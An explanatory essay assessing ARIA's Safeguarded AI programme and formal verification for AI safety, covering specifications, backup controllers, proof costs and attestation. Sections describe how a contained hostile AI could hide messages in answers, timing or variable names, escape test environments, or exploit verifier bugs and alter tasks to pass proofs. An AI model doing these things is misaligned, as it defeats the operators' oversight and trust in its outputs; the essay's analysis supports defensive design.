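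Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes an alternative based on control and continual redesign. Operators watch for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions the designers assumed, and then change the system. He writes in his outline that "Design is never finished". Safeguarded AI can accommodate much of this. A near miss that broke no rule is evidence that γ is too high, and the remedy is a new specification and a new proof. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers can revise often, and such revision is part of Ammann's revised thesis. But this approach depends on near misses, and there may be none before an AI escapes human control.

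### Regions to avoid

Ammann's main reply is that nobody has to formalise human preferences as a whole. Engineers specify which states of a particular system are unacceptable and, separately, what the system should achieve. The verifier's task is then what control engineers call a *reach-avoid problem*. The controller must bring the state x(t) into the set of goal states G at some time T, and keep it outside the set of unsafe states U at every moment up to T. For the grid, U might include states in which the frequency is outside the band, a line is overheated, or a hospital has been without power for more than a minute.

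This makes the job much smaller. Engineers don't need a theory of human welfare to specify that a transformer must not catch fire, and in an established industry they can take much of the unsafe set U from the safety codes. They can also deliberately make U too large and accept some lost performance. But they can describe U only in the model's variables. A rule about hospitals is easy to write if the model includes which line feeds which hospital. If it doesn't include who has a dialysis machine at home, no choice of U will protect those people in particular.

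Both of ARIA's theses also allow specifications that limit harm relative to doing nothing. Such a specification has to define "doing nothing". If it means that nobody balances the grid, the grid soon collapses, and almost anything the controller does looks good by comparison. The test is demanding if it means leaving the present operators in charge.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds also called "risible" the claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He is wrong about railways, where "two trains never occupy the same stretch of track" is a non-trivial property that fits on one line. Ammann names railways among the industries where the approach has useful applications today or in the near future. Hatfield-Dodds has been right so far about AI that gives people advice, and Ammann herself leaves chatbots out.

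### A backup controller that can always take over

Ammann also proposes proving a weaker property. The *black-box simplex architecture* requires verifying only that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety from whatever state the AI has put it in, not that the AI always behaves safely.

Imagine an AI that drives a train towards a red signal at 20 metres per second. The backup controller does nothing but brake. It slows the train by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop. The train is *recoverable* as long as it is at least that far from the signal. Once a second, the system goes through these steps:

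1. The AI proposes what to do next.
2. A small trusted program predicts where the train will be if the AI stays in charge for two more seconds.
3. If the train would still be recoverable, the AI keeps control.
4. If it wouldn't, the backup controller takes over at the next step, while it can still stop the train.

At 250 metres from the signal, two more seconds at full speed would bring the train to 210 metres, so the AI carries on. A second later, at 230 metres, two more seconds would bring it to 190, which is too close. The backup controller therefore takes over at 210 metres and stops the train 10 metres short of the signal.

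The trusted program never inspects the AI's internal workings, and the AI can be a neural network of any size. The guarantee lasts indefinitely, although each prediction covers only two seconds. If the train is recoverable now, the rule ensures that it will still be recoverable a second later, whichever controller is in charge, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. This is a good answer to Dickson's objection that guarantees would hold over short periods at best.

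The architecture makes the proof easier but doesn't make the specification any easier to write. "Recoverable" means recoverable to a safe state, and people still have to say which states are safe. If they count every stationary train as safe, the backup controller may stop one in a burning tunnel. Some actions also can't be undone. An AI with access to customer records could send them out in a single step, and no backup controller could get them back.

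The revised thesis keeps the combination of main controller, monitor and backup for physical systems. But ARIA has turned first to cybersecurity, where harm is often irreversible, so this design will probably matter less to the programme than it would have on a power grid.

### Looking for the holes

People can also improve a specification after writing it. Ammann suggests that narrow AI systems could search for its surprising consequences and show them to the engineers. A search for controllers that obey the frequency rule might well find the one that blacks out Leeds, and any engineer would see the problem. The method is good at finding flaws that people would recognise. It can't find a hazard that the model has no variables for, and a search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that there are none.

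She adds that anyone can inspect and dispute an explicit specification. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, where it is unclear how the text affects what the model tends to do. She admits that openness doesn't close the gap. Openness still matters, though, because a specification includes choices that mathematics can't settle. A household might accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a blackout, but the owner of an aluminium smelter might not, because the metal would solidify in the pots.

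The revised thesis therefore still includes research on how affected groups should deliberate about acceptable risks and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. The specifications are expected to be in probabilistic temporal logic, which few people in those groups can read. Most would have to rely on an English translation, which brings back the original problem of translating between English and logic.

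### Answers with no room for a message

If the AI that produces the answers is hostile, the specification must also guard against hidden messages. An AI that is locked in a secure computer and may only submit designs with proofs could still hide a message in a design, which is called *steganography*. The message might be for another AI or for a person the AI wants to influence.

How much it can send depends on how much choice it has. If k answers satisfy the specification, and the AI may also refuse to answer, it has k + 1 options, so its choice carries at most

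log₂(k + 1) bits.

An AI that can give any of 1,023 acceptable answers, or none, can send 10 bits of information through its choice. If only one answer is acceptable, it can send a single bit by giving the answer or withholding it. Ordinary engineering problems let it send far more. If a protective mask has 100 measurements that can each take any of 1,000 values, the AI can send nearly 1,000 bits, enough for a message of more than 120 characters.

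Ammann therefore wants the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. Where that is too hard, she would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can contain.

Few practical problems have only one solution, so the specification has to rule out all but one. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he would do this with a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers. A mask, for example, must have a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Among the masks that do, the AI must choose the smoothest, then break any tie by choosing the one with the most uniform curvature, and so on down the list. Most of these criteria are there only to limit the AI's choices.

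This makes the proofs harder. The AI has to rule out every other possible mask to show that its mask is the best, whereas it could show that a mask filters well enough by reasoning about that mask alone. The operators would also have to keep the proof away from people, since most theorems have many proofs and the choice among them could carry a message too.

Requiring a unique answer can also make mistakes in the specification more dangerous. Dalrymple says that a unique answer gives no power to the AI that provides it. That is right as far as the AI's own choices go, but the answer can still do harm if the specification leaves something out. If it doesn't mention toxic fibres, the best mask may be full of them. Demanding the single best answer also means demanding an extreme design, where omissions tend to do the most harm. A simple pass mark would allow ordinary masks, but it would also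 let the AI send messages through its choice of design.

### How many bits can people safely read?

According to Ammann's essay, guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so capable that people may be unable to interact with them directly, because they might model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI won't exploit it, and nobody has produced either. Another reader inferred from the uniqueness requirement that the proposal assumes people are safe from hostile messages of fewer than N bits, and so lets them use the AI at most N times.

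The budget can run out quickly. A company that puts 1,000 questions a day to a contained AI could receive 1,000 bits a day through the pattern of answers and refusals. It could shrink this channel by shutting the AI down after the third refusal, which leaves about 167 million possible patterns in 1,000 questions, or roughly 27 bits. But the company would then lose its AI if three questions happened to be too hard.

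Nobody knows a good value for N, as the reader who described the budget conceded. The same reader thought that 1,000 hostile bits would be more dangerous in a minute than in a year, and that each AI could have its own budget only if somebody proved that the AIs couldn't coordinate.

Besides its answers, an AI could send information through the time it takes to reply or the energy it uses, and researchers who study its internal workings might find a message there. If the AI can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply, its timing can carry 10 bits even when only one answer is allowed. Operators can release every answer at a fixed time and even out the power consumption, but they have to think of each channel in advance, so Dietterich's objection applies to a contained AI as well as to one acting in the outside world.

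A bit budget limits how much information an AI can send out, so checking it doesn't require understanding the AI's mind. This is reasonable engineering, similar to the whitelist for DNA machines, but it rules out most of what people now use AI for. A page of ordinary English contains a few thousand bits even after compression, so an AI on a tight budget couldn't explain, advise or teach.

### How much work fits in the box?

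The commenter who asked about psychology also wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only where they could verify both correctness and uniqueness. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that tasks with unique solutions that people could specify generate "somewhere around 5 to 12% of GDP". He introduced the figure with "I guess" and gave no method, list of tasks or country. For the UK, with a GDP of roughly £3 trillion, that share would be £150 billion to £360 billion a year.

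The number supports only weak conclusions. It covers tasks for which somebody could in principle write a specification, given enough time, but most of those specifications don't exist. It also measures what the tasks are worth now, rather than what a contained AI would add by doing them. It is easy to confuse with the 5 per cent in the original thesis, which was a share of the value of unconstrained AI. A credible estimate would require someone to sample real tasks, try to write the specifications, and count how many ended up with a single answer. Dalrymple cited no such exercise, and he himself called the restriction "quite restrictive".

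All of this assumes that the AI stays contained, which Dalrymple considers "the easy part". He thinks people could build containers that even a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. He expects AI companies to develop the technology anyway, because they fear espionage and are already moving up a scale of security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. He thinks the top level is still out of reach but should be attainable within a few years.

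In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. These incidents count against Dalrymple's expectation that commercial pressure will produce a secure container by default. They don't show that one is impossible, because the test environments were not the kind of container he has in mind. Also, RAND's levels grade how well a company protects its models from theft, and a company that does this well may not be able to keep a model from getting out.

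The argument about unique answers was made for the original bet and works poorly for the revised one, in which AI agents write software. An AI that can choose between two equally good names for each of 1,000 variables can hide 1,000 bits of information in the names alone, without changing how the program runs. A tool could replace the names with standard ones, but the AI would still have many choices about how to structure the program. The revised programme therefore needs either AI that isn't trying to smuggle information out or specifications strict enough to make the smuggling harmless.

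### Checking what people meant

Ammann expects trust to end up resting on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the tooling strand is meant to help people write and audit them, for example by drawing out knowledge that experts have never put into words. Her further reading includes a Microsoft Research article, *Intent Formalization*, in which Lahiri (2026) argues that the hardest part of making AI-written software reliable is establishing what the user wanted.

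Even a small request can be ambiguous. Asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might remove both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. A formula can express either reading, but only the user knows which is right. Lahiri considers this reliance on the user the central bottleneck.

Experts can miss the difference too. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

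An automated check found the error. It starts from a case with a known answer, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and confirms that the specification accepts that answer. It then alters the answer in various ways to make it wrong and counts how many wrong versions the specification rejects. The faulty specification would reject [2, 3, 5] but accept [2]. Requiring every shared element to appear in the result corrects this. Across the evaluation, the check found three wrongly rated specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

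Grid engineers could similarly take the record of a day when the operators did well, alter it so that Leeds loses power, and see whether the specification rejects the altered version. This would test the specification only against the kinds of failure that someone thought to introduce.

AI can already draft some specifications, most easily where people have written a detailed standard. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen that turned published descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications and then into provably correct code. Results are weaker without such a standard. On a benchmark of real bugs in large Java projects, conditions that language models wrote from plain-English descriptions caught one bug in eight. Lahiri notes that most current results concern small, self-contained functions, and asks what a specification would even mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

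Safety is even harder to specify for AI agents, because they act on ambiguous instructions in changing surroundings. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes agent programming as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified", and proposes logics for stating what an agent may do, with some of the terms expressed in natural language. To apply the rule "never send a customer anything confidential", for example, something has to judge what is confidential. If a language model does the judging, a proof that the agent obeys the rule is only as good as the model's judgement. ARIA faces this difficulty in one of its new cybersecurity projects, which is about containing agents.

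The most encouraging result in Lahiri's article comes from TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from one request and finds inputs for which their outputs differ. The user then answers a few yes-or-no questions about which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder correctly evaluated AI-written code 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without it, though the group was small and the tasks came from benchmarks.

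TiCoder depends on the user recognising the right answer when they see it. That takes a second for a list of five numbers, but a committee might need a month to decide what a power grid should do after a rare combination of faults. TiCoder also asks only about points where the candidate programs differ. If they all reflect the same misreading of the request, which is quite possible when one language model wrote them all, TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

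## Can proofs be produced and checked at the scale required?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds first objects that AI models are too large to verify, calling their weights "just completely intractable to reason about". Even a very small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as real numbers doesn't help, because computers store them with limited precision and round the result of every calculation. In one 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a proof that assumes x + 1 > x could be mathematically valid but wrong about what the computer does.

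Under both of Safeguarded AI's theses, the frontier model proposes something, such as a grid controller or a piece of software, and the verifier examines the proposal. The objection defeats any plan to prove from a frontier model's weights that it will behave well, but the programme has no such plan. You can check a stranger's claim that 8,051 is 83 × 97 with one multiplication, without knowing how the stranger thinks. Similarly, a 200-line program is no harder to verify if the model that wrote it has ten times as many parameters.

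The reply still requires a lot of work, since every proposal needs its own proof, and a new one whenever somebody changes it. The proposal also has to be small enough to verify. If the best controller for a task is a network with billions of parameters, the objection still applies in full. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to be common. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still want to use large models directly for some tasks and will have to deal with the risks in another way.

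Martinez Sune reminds Andrew Dickson that guaranteed safe AI accepts the randomised calculations mentioned earlier as well as proofs. Suppose a simulator draws days at random from the world model, and the controller gets through n of them without a blackout. If the true chance of a blackout were p per day, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, it falls below 5 per cent after about 30,000 days. So 30,000 days without a blackout support an upper bound of one in ten thousand on the daily chance of a blackout, with 95 per cent confidence, however large the network is. But the simulator needs a probability for everything that might happen, and a saboteur picks the worst moment, which random sampling may never come across.

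### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker mechanically confirms that each rule applies, but the prover has to choose the lines. If each step has ten plausible moves, a prover looking for a 20-step proof has 10²⁰ sequences to consider, while the checker reads 20 lines. Experience eliminates most bad moves, but no known method finds proofs reliably, and if the claim is false the search may never end.

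For a controller, the AI usually searches for a function rather than a line-by-line proof. One such function is the barrier certificate described earlier, which limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Another is a *Lyapunov function*, which shows that a system settles down. Its value keeps falling as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

Let x be the deviation of the grid's frequency from its target, in some convenient unit, and suppose that with the controller in charge

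x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.5·x(t)³.

Small deviations roughly halve at each step, but those above 1 grow. To show that any deviation between −0.9 and 0.9 dies away, an engineer needs a function V that is zero at x = 0, positive elsewhere, and decreases at each step. V(x) = |x| works. A neural network can compute this V with two neurons, one for max(x, 0) and one for max(−x, 0), whose outputs it adds. A network used as V is called a *neural certificate*. In harder problems engineers can't guess V, so they train a network to find it, often together with the controller.

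Training tests V only at sample points, but the verifier has to cover everything in between. One way is to work with intervals. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the next value is at most 0.5·0.6 + 0.5·0.6³ = 0.408. V was at least 0.5 before the step, so it falls for all of the infinitely many values in the interval. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the same calculation gives at most 0.8145, which isn't below 0.8. The verifier therefore splits the interval at 0.85, and both halves pass. If the engineer had claimed stability up to 1.2, the verifier would have found that 1.1 leads to about 1.22, and training would have resumed with 1.1 as a correction. The method fails around zero, where V is already at or near its minimum, so the engineer needs a little algebra there or settles for proving that the deviation shrinks to a tiny band.

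The finished list of intervals is a proof certificate, and anyone can recheck it with a few multiplications per line. But the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. If one variable needs ten intervals, ten variables need 10¹⁰ boxes, and a national grid has thousands of variables. Better methods need far fewer boxes, and engineers can split a large system into parts and combine the proofs. Even so, the rule that checking takes little computation holds much better for a list of logical steps than for a neural certificate. Controllers with a handful of variables are realistic targets for this method, but a national grid in one piece is not.

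### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the innermost part of an operating system and has complete control of the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. Proving that the C code does what its specification requires took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could use. The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

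Most of the effort went into *invariants*, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. A simple one is that every list in memory ends properly. The team proved more than 150 of them. Every feature must preserve every invariant, so the work can grow much faster than the code. One self-contained addition took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke several invariants, took about a person-year to re-verify.

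Before verification began in earnest, students' projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

DARPA then tested how well such proofs protect against attackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that professional hackers spent six weeks with the source code and documentation of several vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers replaced its software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved, among other things, that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. The hackers then spent another six weeks with the new source code and failed to break in.

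In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate the flight controls from a camera program running on Linux, and gave the hackers administrator rights over the Linux side. In one test, the hackers attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera program, but the flight controls kept working as before. The hackers also failed to break out of the Linux side of an unmanned Boeing helicopter.

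These are strong results, although six weeks without a break-in doesn't show that none is possible, and DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The researchers also saved effort by proving full correctness for only a few components, such as seL4. For much of the rest, they used a programming language that rules out certain errors, such as writing to the wrong part of memory. Weak properties can be checked quickly even in very large codebases. According to Fisher and colleagues, Facebook's tool Infer needed less than ten minutes to check a change to a codebase of millions of lines, but it looked for only two kinds of error.

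Proving every part of a large system fully correct by hand would have been impractical. seL4's proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, excluding the time spent developing tools. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods in 2006, so all of them working together would have needed more than two and a half years.

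### How far AI has lowered the cost

For a long time, researchers tested AI provers mainly on competition mathematics. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that proofs about software systems are different because they depend on *lemmas* (intermediate results) specific to one project, and because there is little material to train on. But there are now results for real systems.

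Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They tested it on theorems from seL4, supplying the relevant definitions and lemmas, and on three security projects. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, removed the human proofs from 849 functions in eight verified systems written in Rust and asked AI models to write new ones. In a harder version, they also removed the lemmas into which human experts had divided the argument. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists the results of two other systems on CoqGym, a collection of theorems from existing projects.

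| Prover | Material | Tasks | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cited by Zhang and colleagues | seL4 | 340 | 27% |
| Model trained by Zhang and colleagues | seL4 | 660 | 52% |
| Same model | three security projects | 451 | 54% |
| Cobblestone, cited in *Harnessing Code Agents* | CoqGym | 100 | 48% |
| ProofCoop, cited in *Harnessing Code Agents* | CoqGym | about 11,900 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tested by Yang and colleagues | eight Rust systems | 849 | 94% |
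| Same model, no human lemmas | the functions that had lemmas | 460 | 87% |
| Same model, no human lemmas | the hardest project | 58 | 41% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking. Comparisons within the Rust test are fairer, and there the choice of model mattered a lot. With a general coding agent, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, proved 17 per cent of the tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released that November, proved 94 per cent. Memorisation can't explain the high score, because Opus 4.5 proved 93 per cent of the 157 tasks from a project that was not public when Anthropic trained the model. Stronger models have come out since, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

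The test also shows how much AI gains from a reliable checker that takes little compute to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt, but ended up proving 81 per cent by running the verifier, reading the error messages and trying again.

Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task on average, or about $11,600 for all 849 tasks, far less than years of expert labour would cost. Without the human lemmas, the average rose to $52. One attempt cost more than $500, and the model stopped without completing the task. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars every time they edit a function.

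Invariants were also the main difficulty in the hardest project. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and y = 1, and at each step adds y to x and then doubles y. Then x never becomes negative, but a prover can't show this step by step from "x is at least 0" alone, because that would allow y to be −5. The prover has to prove the stronger claim that x and y are both at least 0, which every step preserves. Finding the right stronger claim is hard when the system has hundreds of variables. Yang and colleagues add that they have no evidence that models can divide a whole project into suitable specifications and lemmas, since people had already written the specifications for their test.

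A project from September 2026 partly answers that doubt. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports verifying xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, including its compiled code. Two researchers directed Claude agents, which worked for 2,153 hours in response to 6,058 prompts. The method handles programs that run at the same time and share memory. The seL4 team had left such programs for later, and the usual benchmarks omit them, according to *Harnessing Code Agents*. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several cloud machines cost extra.

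That price probably understates the cost. The agents read 174 billion tokens, nearly all stored text they had read before, which would come to over $17,000 even at ten cents per million. People who know the subject also did a lot of steering, writing six thousand prompts. Still, two people with commercial AI subscriptions verified an operating system kernel, whereas seL4 took a large team several years.

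For software, the third premise of the original bet looks much more plausible than it did when Dalrymple published it in early 2024. These results also support his decision to leave capability development to commercial laboratories. They strengthen the case for the revised thesis, which is about software, but they are much less informative about the original one, because none of them concerns a probabilistic certificate for a physical system.

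Even if AI writes every proof, as Ammann expects, people will still have to understand the specifications, which can be much longer than the proofs. Tasks in the Rust test averaged 54 lines of human proof and 498 lines of specification, and in the hardest project the specification averaged 2,037 lines.

### Faults that a valid proof leaves in place

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, all with machine-checked proofs, that let groups of servers keep consistent copies of data. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in their protocols.

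Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. One server crashed if a request arrived in more than one piece. Another let a client hide a command inside the name of a data item. A third accepted duplicate messages and overwrote new data with old. Two bugs were in specifications or their tests, and one of these specifications didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice. The remaining three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

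Other cases follow a similar pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe how a compiler researcher, John Regehr, bombarded C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The verified compiler CompCert had a few, which lay in a part without a proof and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no errors in the verified part that made it produce wrong code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses faults in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. There the design was sound and programmers made mistakes in turning it into code. (Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in the lesson that proofs aren't enough.)

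Proof removed the errors it covered, so these faults are a poor argument against it. They do support testing the boundaries of verified software, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The revised programme can reduce the problem by verifying more of the connecting code, now that proofs take less effort. On a power grid, however, the connecting layer includes sensors, cables and people, and most of it will never have a proof.

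Errors in verification tools are more dangerous for ARIA than their number suggests. A human programmer has little reason to look for ways to fool the verifier, but an AI that is rewarded whenever a proof passes may stumble on them, and a hostile AI would search for them. The researchers who run these tests already take precautions. Zhang and colleagues reject any proof that contains "sorry", a command that makes the proof assistant Isabelle accept a step without proof. Yang and colleagues instructed the models not to cheat and used a separate program to stop them from altering the task.

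The best defence is a checker so small that people can examine all of it, and ARIA asks for one in both of its theses. Klein and colleagues say that Isabelle can export its proofs to such a checker. The 94 per cent result, however, comes from Verus, which relies on a large automatic solver for much of the reasoning. An error in the solver could let a false claim through, so Verus is a less suitable foundation for a gatekeeper that has to withstand a hostile AI.

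### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson also argues that a proof of safety for a DNA synthesiser could be correct and still not describe the machine the buyer receives. The wiring might differ from the design, or the manufacturer might have added a backdoor. Inspecting every transistor to find out may be impossible in practice, and anyone with enough access to do it could also tamper with the machine. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to allow.

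Cryptography answers part of this. Some computers contain a security chip with a secret key, and an inspector can question it from a distance by a procedure called *remote attestation*:

1. The inspector sends the computer a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a *hash* of the software the computer has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its key.
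4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the program in the proof.

The random number prevents the computer from replaying an old answer. The inspector doesn't have to open the case to learn which program the computer loaded, and can even check over the internet. Some advocates of guaranteed safe AI would add sensors that erase the key if anyone tampers with the hardware. The inspector still has to trust the company that made the chip, and attestation can't reveal a faulty transistor elsewhere in the machine.

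Engineers can also extend the proof to lower levels of the system. The first seL4 proof stopped at the C code, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, listed 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code as unverified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports going much further: in five weeks, one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed agents that built and verified a chain from an application, through a compiler, to the design of a processor, which was then sent for manufacture. No human reviewed the proofs. Hickey is describing his own work, and outsiders would have to examine what was proved at each link.

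Even a perfect chain of this kind covers only the design. The factory may still produce a defective chip or add something to it, and only testing and inspection can detect either problem. The chance of such a fault is part of δ, the probability that the model doesn't match the world.

How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. A grid operator can buy its own hardware, install the verified controller itself, test it for months and keep strangers out of the building. Dickson's objection adds little to the ordinary risks it faces in buying computers. A government that wants to know what a foreign AI company is running in its data centres has to trust a chip it didn't make, in a building it may not be able to enter.

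## What have the funded projects shown so far?

In early 2025, Zac Hatfield-Dodds commented under Ammann's essay that guaranteed safe AI was "vaporware", a software industry term for a product that a company announces but never ships. He wanted a working demonstration and wrote that detailed papers and posts didn't persuade him. By November 2026, the teams funded by Safeguarded AI had produced mathematical theory, some early software and a detailed study of one industry's supply chains, but ARIA had not reported a quantitative guarantee for any real system.

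Another commenter thought the charge unfair. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old, and the commenter knew of nobody in the field who had promised a major project for 2024. Several researchers wanted to sort out the concepts first and then use the better AI tools they expected soon. Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended the same approach in *Provably Safe AI* (2024). They wrote that a verified system that took a software team a year in 2024 might take an AI an afternoon two years later, so it made sense to prepare for those tools instead of building much with the existing ones.

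This was a fair defence at the time. The forecast behind it was also roughly right for software, although the two researchers who verified the small operating system xv6 in 2026 needed over 2,000 hours of work by AI agents rather than an afternoon. But the defence is only valid for a limited time, because Dalrymple promised in his original thesis that there would be a demonstration by the end of the programme. In 2022 he had estimated that the whole approach would take five to ten years, though he told The Cognitive Revolution that Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, had expected 30 to 60. The commenter also said that the projects ARIA was funding should serve as tests, and ARIA has since dropped the phase in which most of that testing would have happened.

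### The bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds had already put money on his doubts. Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed 14 projects that would advance their agenda, one of which was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or in the hands of a lock-picker. He called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, because he was claiming that the projects should happen and not that they would. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Goldhaber and Omohundro's readers can follow the negotiation under the essay, where the two men settled on these terms:

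- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if its proof doesn't cover mechanical picking, or if fewer than three copies of the lock exist.
- If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers may study it beforehand.
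- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, but by July 2026 nobody had yet reported a verified lock in the discussion, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win at the first deadline.

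Would his victory show that the method doesn't work? In *What's the deal with evals*, Quinn Dougherty sketched one way for Goldhaber to win. Somebody would express the relevant physics in a formal language, then build a library of mechanical parts on top of it and a toolkit for designing locks. An AI or a very patient person would then prove that, on every path through the simulated physics, the lock opens only if somebody has used the key. Finally, a factory would make the lock, and everyone would fail to pick it. Dougherty thought that the physics and the library were the real achievement, and that choosing the wrong level of physical detail would make most of the later work useless.

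Nobody seems to have got far with even the first step. Under the bet's final terms, Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody tries, although he had offered to discuss a version that would count only if someone registered an attempt. A win by default would be evidence more about effort than feasibility. The lack of progress is still somewhat embarrassing for the advocates, because a lock is small, closed and familiar, and they chose the example themselves. If they couldn't interest a funder or a few engineers in a lock, they will struggle to do so for a power grid.

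The discussion also raised a specification problem when one reader asked whether a key-shaped electronic gadget with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro proposed redesigning the lock. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is right, and lock-pickers exploit this. He would separate these functions so that the part an intruder can reach contains no information about the correct key. This makes the proof much easier, as the whitelist does for DNA machines.

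The lock was not an ARIA project, so the bet concerns the wider group of proposals. ARIA's programme has to be judged by what its own teams have produced.

### Tooling: theorems and an early database

ARIA asked its theory teams for one joint result, a document defining the programme's modelling languages. The teams' grants were small by the programme's standards. The University of Oxford listed one, for work on the mathematics of probability, at £682,000. In 2026 Dalrymple said the joint document would run to hundreds of pages and come out in September. ARIA's programme page still didn't mention it in November, so it may be late, though the theorists could have released it elsewhere.

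The simple method in the previous section failed because the effort of checking a certificate grows exponentially with the number of variables. Capucci and Myers, who both lead theory projects in the programme, work on this problem in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). They give rules for combining the certificates of separate parts by assume-guarantee reasoning, the method Dalrymple wants to use for large proofs.

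For a small example of how this works, take two devices on the same power line. Let x and y be the errors in their voltages, in some convenient unit, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + 0.2·x(t).

One engineer assumes that y stays between −1 and 1. If x is between −2 and 2 now, its size at the next step is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, so it stays in that range. A second engineer assumes that x stays between −2 and 2. If y is between −1 and 1 now, its size at the next step is at most 0.5·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.9, so it also stays in its range. Each engineer has guaranteed what the other assumed, so if both errors start within their ranges, they remain there for ever. Neither engineer had to analyse the other's device. The argument avoids circularity because it uses the guarantees about the current step only to prove those about the next.

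Verifying devices separately can greatly reduce the number of checks. If ten such devices form a chain and the verifier divides each variable's range into ten intervals, it must check 10¹⁰ boxes to verify the whole chain at once. Verifying each device separately involves only two variables, the device's own state and its neighbour's, so the total falls to ten times 10², or 1,000 boxes.

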